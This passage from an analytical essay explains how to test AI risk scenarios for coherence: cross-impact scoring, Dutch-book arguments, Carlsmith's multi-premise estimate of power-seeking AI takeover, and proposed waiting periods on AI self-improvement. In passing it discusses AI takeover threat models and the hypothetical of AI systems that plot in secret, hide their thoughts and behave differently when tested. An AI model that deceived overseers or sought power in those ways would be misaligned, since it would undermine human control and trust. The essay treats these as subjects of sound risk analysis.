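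The project explains four of its rules, which together would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Most of the remaining reduction therefore came from other judgements, including which scenarios were similar and which would be useful to policymakers.

One of the four rules shows why definitions have to come first. It excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. The project's list of factors defines a narrow lead as less than one year, so the front-runner can't be American. The rule then makes sense if one also assumes the front-runner won't be Chinese. But the explanation of the rule describes the same factor as an American lead of at least one year. Under that definition, the scenarios aren't contradictory, because an American company could be a year ahead of everyone, including its Chinese rivals.

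Another rule may remove a realistic future. It excludes an AI arms race between the United States and China in which AI has not yet sped up AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without that speedup. But governments could start a race because they expect the speedup. With nine true-or-false factors, excluding one pair of values removes a quarter of all combinations, so a mistake in this rule removes 128 scenarios.

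The Centre for Future Generations is open about a third rule, which is unrelated to consistency. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, not because those futures were unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means that the number of scenarios involving misuse is not evidence that open-weight models are dangerous.

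The project also chose its nine factors to be as independent of each other as possible. It dropped sudden takeoff, rapid uptake of AI and job loss because it considered them causes or consequences of other factors. Leaving them out makes the table smaller, but it also prevents anyone from using the table to check whether a scenario's takeoff speed fits its deployment or its effect on jobs. Someone who wants to find contradictions needs to keep factors that affect each other.

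Scored methods are less common in work on AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposes that for particularly important decisions, AI companies use cross-impact analysis, the older family of methods that Weimer-Jehle's comes from. It cites earlier work that used cross-impact analysis to generate scenarios for AI and society, but warns that the technique is very complex.

### Language models as judges

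Supplying the scores is most of the work. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten global systems with three to five possible states each. That gives between 59,000 and 9.8 million combinations, which software can test. But if each system has four states, people first have to agree on 1,440 scores.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave this work to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, made by Google, where one of them works. The model played five experts, in fields such as policy, technology and public opinion, discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. They were told to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to settle on one score for each effect and say how confident they were.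 The transcripts of this and two later simulated workshops run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the reason for a score. Ross and Ross say the approach could produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months.

The experiment shows that a language model can fill in a large table and give reasons, but not that its scores are as good as those of real experts. Five characters played by one model all rely on the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help somewhat, though those models may have been trained on much of the same text. When scoring AI scenarios, a model might repeat what most writers on AI assume. If most of them think that a fast takeoff produces a large lead, the model will probably give that effect a high score, whether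 or not the writers had good reasons.

A better use of language models would be to have several models and several people score the same table separately, then discuss the effects whose scores differ. It also makes sense to have models give only the individual scores and to add them up with ordinary software. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) note in *Polyscene* that scenarios written entirely by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent.

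A follow-up study, *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026), treats the model's scores as uncertain. In one set of 500 simulations, the computer drew each score at random from a range around the original, with a wider range where the simulated experts had been less confident. Fourteen simulations (2.8 percent) ended with high emissions, which hardly ever happened in the other sets. These simulations also included random shocks, so uncertainty about the scores may not be the only cause. The 2.8 percent is not the probability that Germany will have high emissions.

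Ross sees such simulations as a way to explore expert judgements and considers it inadmissible to present them as a quantitative analysis of how the real world will change. That warning applies even more strongly when the experts are simulated.

### Surprising futures and the order of events

A scenario can fail a consistency test because experts misunderstand how the world works. If they all believe that a fast takeoff produces a large lead, a future in which five companies reach superintelligence in the same month will get a low score. Governments may be least prepared for that future. Ross also reports that Salo and colleagues criticized consistency rules because they can leave very few scenarios or none, and methods without probabilities because they can understate risks.

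One remedy is to keep some scenarios that narrowly fail and ask what would make them possible. Another is to choose scenarios for their variety. The two consistent scenarios in the AI example differ in all four factors, but a government that prepared only for those two would have no plan for a fast takeoff combined with wide deployment. Variety cannot fully replace consistency, because impossible scenarios can also be varied.

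A consistent scenario can also make a poor story. Ross and Ross warn that their method checks only whether each state has enough support from the others. In the scenario their simulated panel chose, German climate policy becomes much stricter in 2045 because of a random change, and public acceptance falls over the next five years for unrelated reasons. A reader would want to know why the government acted then, and whether the stricter policy caused the fall.

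Basic versions of both methods test a single moment, which is part of the problem. Under the scope rule, narrow deployment during a takeoff is compatible with wide deployment five years later. An analyst can allow for this by treating the two as separate factors. But as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, both methods still produce an end state without the events that lead to it.

They give the example of an oil cartel that imposes an embargo and later splits up, while the embargo stays in force. The cartel was united when it imposed the embargo, and nothing prevented it from splitting afterwards. The contradiction appears only after the split, because a divided cartel can't enforce an embargo. An AI scenario would have the same fault if governments agreed to pause AI development, the agreement collapsed, and every company kept obeying it with no new reason to do so.

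Their program, Polyscene, starts from a description of the present and a list of possible events. It searches for sequences of events that stay consistent with a set of rules throughout, and returns one scenario for each ending it can reach within a fixed number of events. It does not rank the endings by likelihood, so familiar endings get no advantage.

In one trial, the program started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. In its scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did so by the start of 2026. In a second trial, on shipping, it found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The results are promising, but Abdelwahed and colleagues published the program after the events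 had happened. A fairer test would be to publish a set of AI scenarios now and check whether it includes what happens over the next few years.

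## Checking the probabilities attached to premises

A scenario can pass every consistency test and still be very unlikely, because cross-impact scores are not probabilities. To estimate how likely a threat is, an author has to give each premise a probability, and those probabilities can contradict each other even when the premises do not.

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to every possible outcome could produce all of them. The probability that a premise is true and the probability that it is false must therefore add up to 100 percent, and two wordings of the same premise must get the same probability.

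### How likely a combination can be

For any premises A and B, the chance that both are true has an upper and a lower limit:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose an author gives premise A a 70 percent chance of being true and premise B a 60 percent chance. The chance that both are true is at most 60 percent, because both can be true only when B, the less likely one, is true. A is false 30 percent of the time and B 40 percent, so at least one is false at most 70 percent of the time, which leaves at least a 30 percent chance that both are true. The author can therefore coherently give the combination any probability from 30 to 60 percent, but not 20 or 65.

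With n premises, the lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Six premises with a 90 percent chance each have a joint probability between 40 and 90 percent. If they are independent, it is 53 percent. Because the individual probabilities allow such a wide range, the author also has to say how the premises affect each other.

### Why incoherent numbers lose bets

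The best-known argument for obeying these rules is about betting. The forecaster in an earlier example gives a 20 percent chance that superintelligent AI will exist before 2035 and a 30 percent chance that it will take over before 2035. Suppose this forecaster treats each probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and will buy or sell at that price. A bettor sells the forecaster a takeover ticket for 30 cents and buys a superintelligence ticket from them for 20 cents.

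The forecaster is now down 10 cents. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, neither ticket pays and the 10 cents are gone. If it arrives and takes over, both tickets pay and cancel out, so the loss is still 10 cents. If it arrives and does not take over, the forecaster owes $1 and has lost $1.10. (Collecting after a takeover might be difficult, but the prices are wrong either way.)

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A forecaster can refuse to bet, but the guaranteed loss still shows that no way of assigning probabilities to all the possible outcomes would agree with all of their numbers.

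The argument doesn't show which number is wrong. Changing both to 25 percent would make the forecast coherent, but would imply that superintelligence is certain to take over if it arrives in time. A forecaster who thinks it might not take over needs a larger correction, which has to be based on evidence about AI. Coherent forecasts can also be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is coherent but certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent.

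### Multiplying the wrong numbers

The most common error in multi-step risk estimates is to multiply the overall probabilities of the premises. For two premises, A and B, the correct calculation is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A.

Suppose a fast and a slow takeoff are equally likely. Premise A is that one developer gets far ahead of the others, and premise B is that governments have no time to react. Each has a probability of 0.9 in a fast takeoff and 0.1 in a slow one, and the two are independent within each scenario. The probability that both are true is then 0.81 in a fast takeoff and 0.01 in a slow one, so the joint probability is the average, 0.41. Multiplying the overall probabilities of A and B, which are 0.5 each, gives 0.25, which is too low.

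If B is instead the premise that the whole economy already depends on the AI system, with a probability of 0.1 in the fast world and 0.9 in the slow one, the overall probabilities are still 0.5 and their product is still 0.25. But the chance that both premises are true is 0.09 in each world, and therefore 0.09 overall. Hidden dependence between premises can therefore make a risk look too small or too large.

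This is because A is evidence about which world we are in. If A is true, the probability of the fast world rises from 0.5 to 0.9. That raises the probability of the first version of B from 0.5 to 0.82 and lowers that of the second to 0.18.

Longer chains make the error worse. If six premises each have a probability of 0.9 in the fast world and 0.1 in the slow one, multiplying their overall probabilities gives 1.6 percent, but the true figure is 27 percent. If the probabilities are reversed for three of the six, the true figure is 0.07 percent. An author can avoid this error by estimating the whole chain separately for each world, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each world is. Other factors besides takeoff speed, such as how competent governments are, can also link premises and may need the same treatment.

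### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the best-known multi-step estimate of AI risk, avoids the basic error by making each premise conditional on those before it. The report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science and strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

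Others have assigned probabilities to the same premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave off-the-cuff estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to do the same. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median estimates from May 2023.

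| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
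| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate for catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10 percent. Carlsmith (2025), in *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That figure has no end date, so it is not a further revision of the 2070 estimate.

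He also warned from the start that his numbers were unstable. With low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

The table shows that the disagreement is mostly about the last three premises. The superforecasters gave the first three a joint probability of 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent, but gave the last three only 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. They were more worried than he was that people would build systems that are hard to make safe, but far less worried about what would happen next. Part of the gap is ethical, because the last premise is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power, and Carlsmith is reluctant to defer to forecasters on that.

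The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. Group medians can differ like this even if every member's probabilities are coherent. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, a second gives 90 and 10 percent, and a third gives 20 and 20 percent. The median for each premise is 20 percent, which gives a product of 4 percent. The three people's own products are 9, 9 and 4 percent, with a median of 9 percent. Only the individual answers can show whether any forecaster's probabilities were incoherent.

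Carlsmith's probabilities are slightly inconsistent if taken exactly. Besides his six-premise argument, he wrote a version with three premises, to which he assigned 65, 35 and 20 percent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the short version must be at least as likely as the long one. But the probabilities in the short version multiply to 4.6 percent, and those in the long version to 5.1 percent. The difference is well within the rounding of his estimates, and raising the last figure from 20 to 23 percent would remove it.

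### Do long chains understate risk?

Soares accepts that Carlsmith's premises are conditional but thinks that splitting an argument into steps still lowers the final probability, because people like to seem reasonably uncertain and so stay near 50 percent on each step. Six such steps give about 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, whatever the subject.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and, according to *multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination. Silver's 50 percent for each of the two remaining stages would have implied only 25 percent. Passing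 the early stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, which should have raised the odds for the later ones. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's rule that a forecaster must imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. One election is weak evidence of a general bias, but the mechanism is the same as in the two-world example.

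Soares's own numbers are some evidence of the effect. He got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, though he had expected the second figure to be lower. Carlsmith's two versions both came to about 5 percent, which suggests that the number of steps didn't determine his answer. But he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one, and tried to make them agree, so this is weak evidence too.

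Carlsmith replies that some claims really do require many things to go a certain way. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Refusing to split that into steps would hide how unlikely it is. If several premises share a cause, such as a fast takeoff or general incompetence in society's response, he thinks the author should make that cause a premise. He sees less reason to link the difficulty of making AI safe with the date when it arrives.

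The most important link may be between the fourth and fifth premises. Soares thinks an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage will rarely be too weak to disempower humanity, so the world is unlikely to get a warning it can recover from. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise. If he doubled it to 80 percent and changed nothing else, his overall probability would rise to about 10 percent.

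Soares also suggests splitting the case for survival into steps. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 percent would put survival at 22.5 percent. If the same person accepted Carlsmith's 5 percent for catastrophe, the two figures would add up to 27.5 percent instead of nearly 100. Carlsmith correctly objects that survival doesn't require all three conditions, which would explain some of the gap. Anyone who uses a multi-step estimate should still build the opposite case in the same way, because a large gap shows that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

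### Do detailed stories feel too likely?

The opposite criticism is that people find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to participants an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. According to Mind Matters (2025), many kept to this answer even after someone pointed out the error.

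Mind Matters argues that participants were reading a story and saying what they would expect of Linda, not calculating a probability. That may mean they weren't irrational, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how probable an AI scenario is. "AI takes over after spies steal a model and two AIs make a secret pact" can't be more likely than "AI takes over", even if it is easier to imagine. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

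Both criticisms can be right because they apply to different habits. Multiplying cautious estimates tends to give a probability that is too low, while judging a story as a whole tends to give one that is too high.

Listing many separate routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. Suppose an author describes six routes, each with a 10 percent chance. Adding them gives 60 percent, which is right only if no two can happen together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 47 percent. If they all depend on the same failure, the chance could be as low as 10 percent.

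*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes having one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Separating the two tasks should help, because people who have spent weeks on a story are poor judges of how likely it is. But the argument for separating them rests on a mathematical model, and underwriters can also find a vivid story convincing.

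### Testing forecasters automatically

Few people write down enough related probabilities for anyone to check them thoroughly. Language models can answer thousands of related questions, so they are easier to test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system that takes a forecasting question, generates logically related ones, asks a model each question separately, and checks the answers for consistency against ten rules.

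The main score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. An answer fails if it is about as bad as giving an event 50 percent and its opposite 60 percent. The score is stricter near 0 and 100 percent, where many estimates of AI risk lie. Giving an event 89 percent and its opposite 1 percent also misses a total of 100 percent by ten points, but it scores more than five times as badly as 50 and 60. A second score measures how many standard deviations the answers are from those of a forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts the results.

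The table gives results on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, using the profit score. The middle column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke each rule. The last column shows how strongly violations correlated with inaccuracy across all the forecasters tested, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Paleka and colleagues measured inaccuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

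| Rule | Broken by o1-mini | Correlation with inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 |
| Rewording A doesn't change its probability | 56% | 0.57 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 0.51 |
| A plus B equals "either" plus "both" | 65% | 0.20 |
| "Both" stays within its limits | 24% | 0.68 |
| "Either" stays within its limits | 48% | 0.14 |
| "Either" equals A plus "B without A" | 60% | 0.20 |
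| "Both" equals A times "B given A" | 41% | 0.92 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 |
| A equals the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not B" | 47% | 0.20 |

Multi-step risk estimates depend on the rule with the strongest correlation. Its correlation was also high on questions generated from news articles, at 0.71, compared with −0.36 for the rule about opposites. Some of the correlation is probably due to better models being better at everything, and the study covered only a small range of models.

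Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit particular coherence rules. The adjusted forecasts broke those rules less often, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other coherence rules. A forecaster can pass several of the coherence tests by answering 50 percent to every question.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the next day's returns for individual stocks. They calculated the largest profit that anyone could guarantee by betting on all of a model's answers together, rather than checking one rule at a time. In one especially bad case, a model gave 40 percent to one range of returns, 38.33 percent to the next range and 81.67 percent to the two combined, although the two add up to 78.33. Someone who split a $1 stake equally over three bets would gain 1.1 cents whatever happened. The profit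 also shows how much the probabilities would have to change to become coherent, which in this case is 1.1 percentage points each.

The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by guaranteed profit and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

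Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B are more relevant to AI scenarios, whose premises are closely connected. The model became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also increased its incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. One of the most damaging was that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. Random variation explains little of this, because 95 percent of answers were identical in all five repetitions.

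Asking all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. Someone who wants a model's probabilities for the premises of a risk argument could therefore ask for them separately to find conflicts, then together to get a coherent set. The same could work with people, though these experiments did not test it.

These checks work before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts for returns as far as ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. This is useful for AI risk because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. Without them, nobody yet knows whether the forecasters who are most coherent about AGI are also the most accurate.

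## Repairing the argument and choosing which threats to work on

An author who finds that two premises conflict can drop or weaken one, add a premise that reconciles them, or split the argument into separate scenarios. In the earlier example, someone says that disaster will come without warning because AI leaps ahead inside one laboratory, and also that nobody will be able to switch the system off because the whole economy runs on it.

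An author should drop a premise when the conclusion follows without it. Suppose the argument also includes the premise that the system has copied itself to computers around the world. Those copies would make the system hard to switch off even if no business used it, so the author can delete the claim about the economy. Authors should try this repair first, because removing a premise can only raise the probability that all the premises are true.

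Weakening a premise is right when the conclusion needs only part of it. For example, an argument that nobody would switch a system off may not need the whole economy to depend on it. It may be enough that the developer and the government do, because the people who could switch it off work for one or the other. Those two organisations could come to depend on a system within months, while a whole economy probably could not. The author then has to check that the weaker premise still supports the conclusion, since a government that uses AI only to draft letters could easily switch it off.

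If the argument needs both premises, the author can add one that connects them, such as that the economy already depended on a weaker system. Adding an uncertain premise lowers the probability that the argument supports. If the other premises have a 20 percent chance of all being true, and the new one has a 30 percent chance of being true when they are, that probability falls to 6 percent. Leaving it at 20 percent would treat the new premise as certain.

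Splitting the argument is right when each version can stand by itself. In the fast version, there is no warning, but the economy does not yet depend on the system. In the slow version, the economy depends on it, but people have had years of warning. Suppose the fast version has a 40 percent chance of happening and the slow version has a 60 percent chance. If the chance of disaster is 15 percent in the fast version and 5 percent in the slow one, the overall risk is 9 percent. The author still has to explain why the developer can't switch the system off in the fast version and why people ignored the warnings in the slow one.

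The kind of conflict limits which repairs are possible. If a word changes meaning during the argument, the author has to choose one definition and see which premise fails. If the numbers don't fit together, the author has to change one of them and should use the evidence to decide which. If two premises are in tension, the author can keep both, but has to explain how both could be true and lower their joint probability. If no repair leaves a plausible argument, the author should give it up, though there may be other reasons to believe its conclusion.

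### Misusing a consistency check

A contradiction in one route to AI catastrophe should lower the probability of that route, but critics sometimes dismiss the whole risk. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance, with 6 points from one route and 4 from other routes that could not happen together with it. If a critic shows that the first route contradicts itself, and the repaired version has only a 2 percent chance, the total should fall to 6 percent. Similarly, a contradiction in an argument that AI is safe removes a reason for confidence without adding a new route to disaster.

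Another mistake is to treat a consistent story as a likely one. The Centre for Future Generations produced about ten types of scenario, and a reader who considered them equally likely would give each a 10 percent chance. If the team had merged two similar types, the same reader would give each of the remaining nine about 11 percent. The combined chance of the two merged types would fall from 20 percent to 11 only because the scenarios were grouped differently.

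People can also patch an argument until nothing could count against it. Someone who claims that AI systems are secretly plotting against us might respond to clean test results by saying the systems knew they were being tested. If researchers look inside the systems and find nothing, the response might be that the systems have learned to hide their thoughts, and if the systems behave well for years, that they are waiting. Each of these explanations could be true, but if each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, all three together have only a 51 percent chance. They also leave no observation that would change the person's mind. A sceptic makes the same mistake by deciding, after every AI success, that the task never required intelligence.

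The remedy is to say in advance what would lower the probability. Kokotajlo's suggestion that the leading AI companies in *AI 2027* merge with or crush their competitors meets this standard, because his version of the story would be wrong if AI reached that stage and the companies were still independent rivals.

### How a composite scenario distorts priorities

A composite scenario combines incompatible features of different worlds, which can lead people to fund the wrong work. Suppose a government sees a 40 percent chance of a world with fast AI progress and a 60 percent chance of one with slow progress, and can afford one more programme. The table scores how much good each programme would do in each world, with a composite in the last column.

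| Programme | Fast world | Slow world | Weighted value | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight inside AI laboratories | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Public defences, such as air filters and software fixes | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Help for displaced workers | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |

The composite takes rapid progress from the fast world and wide job loss from the slow one. Its assumption that defences are useless comes from a third story, in which attackers get new AI and defenders get none. The composite therefore ranks defences last, but no weighting of the two worlds could put them below help for workers, because defences do more good than that help in the fast world and as much in the slow one. The composite also makes oversight look far better than defences, though the real difference is only 0.4 points.

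That advantage disappears if the fast world is slightly less likely. With w as the fast world's weight, the first two programmes tie when 10w + 2(1 − w) = 3w + 6(1 − w), which gives w = 4/11, or about 0.36. The government's estimate of 0.4 is close enough that better evidence could easily change the decision.

The government can use the same scores to work out what such evidence is worth. Suppose a study is equally likely to raise the fast world's weight to 0.5 or lower it to 0.3. At 0.5 the government would choose oversight, worth 6, and at 0.3 it would choose defences, worth 5.1. The average is 5.55, compared with 5.2 without the study, so the study is worth up to 0.35 points. Knowing for certain which world was coming would be worth 2.4 points. A study that could only move the weight to 0.38 or 0.42 would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would choose oversight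 either way.

The scores are uncertain too. If oversight were worth 8 in the fast world instead of 10, its weighted value would be 4.4 and defences would rank first. Programmes also do less good per dollar as they grow, so a government with a larger budget should probably fund more than one.

### Which premises does a waiting period need?

Real policies can be tested in the same way, by asking in which worlds they would work. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in AI research. According to details quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities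 of future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The policy depends on the premise that each new model speeds up research much more than the last one did, because researchers can keep using the old model while they wait. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.4 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does research that would take 120 days without AI, instead of 144. With the new model, it makes up the missing 24 days' worth in 10 days. If the new model made research four times as fast, the wait would set the company back 30 days.

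The wait applies to every new frontier model, so the delays add up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the total using the AI Futures Project's modelling. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six model generations, and the table extends his calculation to the longer wait.

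| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Loss of control after six generations (Häggström's method) | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |

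Häggström's method gives longer delays because he generously assumes that research stops during each wait. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Since the first three rows rely on the same group's modelling, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

These estimates conflict with one of the proposal's aims. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote the essay's claim that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is much less than a year. At the same ratio of delay to waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the ratio was lower for the 60-day wait than for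 the 14-day one. Amodei could repair the argument by proposing a longer wait, relying on the other four principles for the rest of the delay, or claiming a smaller reduction in risk. The proposal already allows the first two.

The policy also needs a premise about rivals. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind, so American companies could lose their lead during a 126-day delay if Chinese companies did not wait. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 93 days exclude unreleased models and the delay builds up gradually. Still, the argument needs the premise that the real lead is longer or that China slows down too. Amodei's September plan partly supplies this premise by calling for coordination with China and continued limits on chip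 exports.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small, and does not say that this will take many years. They therefore disagree about China largely because they disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely.

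The details of a waiting period depend on further premises. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would let companies keep training during the wait, reasoning that if training stopped, better methods would accumulate and produce a larger jump later. The proposed rule covers a group of related models once any of them is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

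The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when a company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that Patel considers public release less dangerous than letting a model improve its successors, so a company that is afraid to release a model should not use it for that either. This makes sense if the main danger is a takeover from inside a laboratory. But it also encourages companies to release the model sooner, which is a problem if the main danger is misuse, because criminals could get the model before hospitals have installed their fixes. Someone who worries about both risks has to compare them.

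A different approach lets companies deploy a model only if they can convince outside auditors that it is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The approach also assumes that the danger comes from deployment, but thieves could steal a company's research methods before it deploys anything. A fixed wait does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe, but it lets the company use the model afterwards even if it is unsafe.

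Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay therefore does almost nothing to slow AI down. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That security work could be valuable if the threat is theft or an AI that misuses the company's systems. People debating whether the delay was worthwhile should first agree on what it was meant to achieve.

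### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, instead of planning around one date. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some investments, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, are useful whenever AGI arrives. Other choices depend on the timeline, such as a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which assumes that job losses will build up over years. Even then, a government has to prepare early, because it takes years to pass laws and expand retraining programmes.

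Planning without probabilities helps a government decide what to prepare for, but it can change how the government divides its money. In the example above, a planner who ignored the weights and chose the programme with the best worst case would pick defences over oversight, because defences are worth at least 3 in either world and oversight could be worth only 2. That choice is reasonable for someone who distrusts the weights, but it gives up some expected value.

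Sarma and colleagues also want planners to set triggers for reconsidering their assumptions. Two examples are AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios in which AGI is far off. The second trigger needs a careful definition, because a company could automate half of its research tasks and still depend on people for the ones that limit its progress.

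One argument against triggers that automatically set off a response is that it is hard to know in advance which thresholds will matter or what the right response will be. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. But officials can keep explaining away triggers that commit nobody to anything. One compromise is to write down beforehand which premise a trigger would change and by how much, and leave the response open.

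The RAND study applies the rule about separate cases to its recommendations. It acknowledges that some of the views it collects contradict each other, so not all of the research it proposes can be important. If AGI arrives very soon, most of that research will not matter.

### What experts' rankings can tell a planner

A government could also ask experts which risks are worst. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts this question in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, looking five years ahead. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

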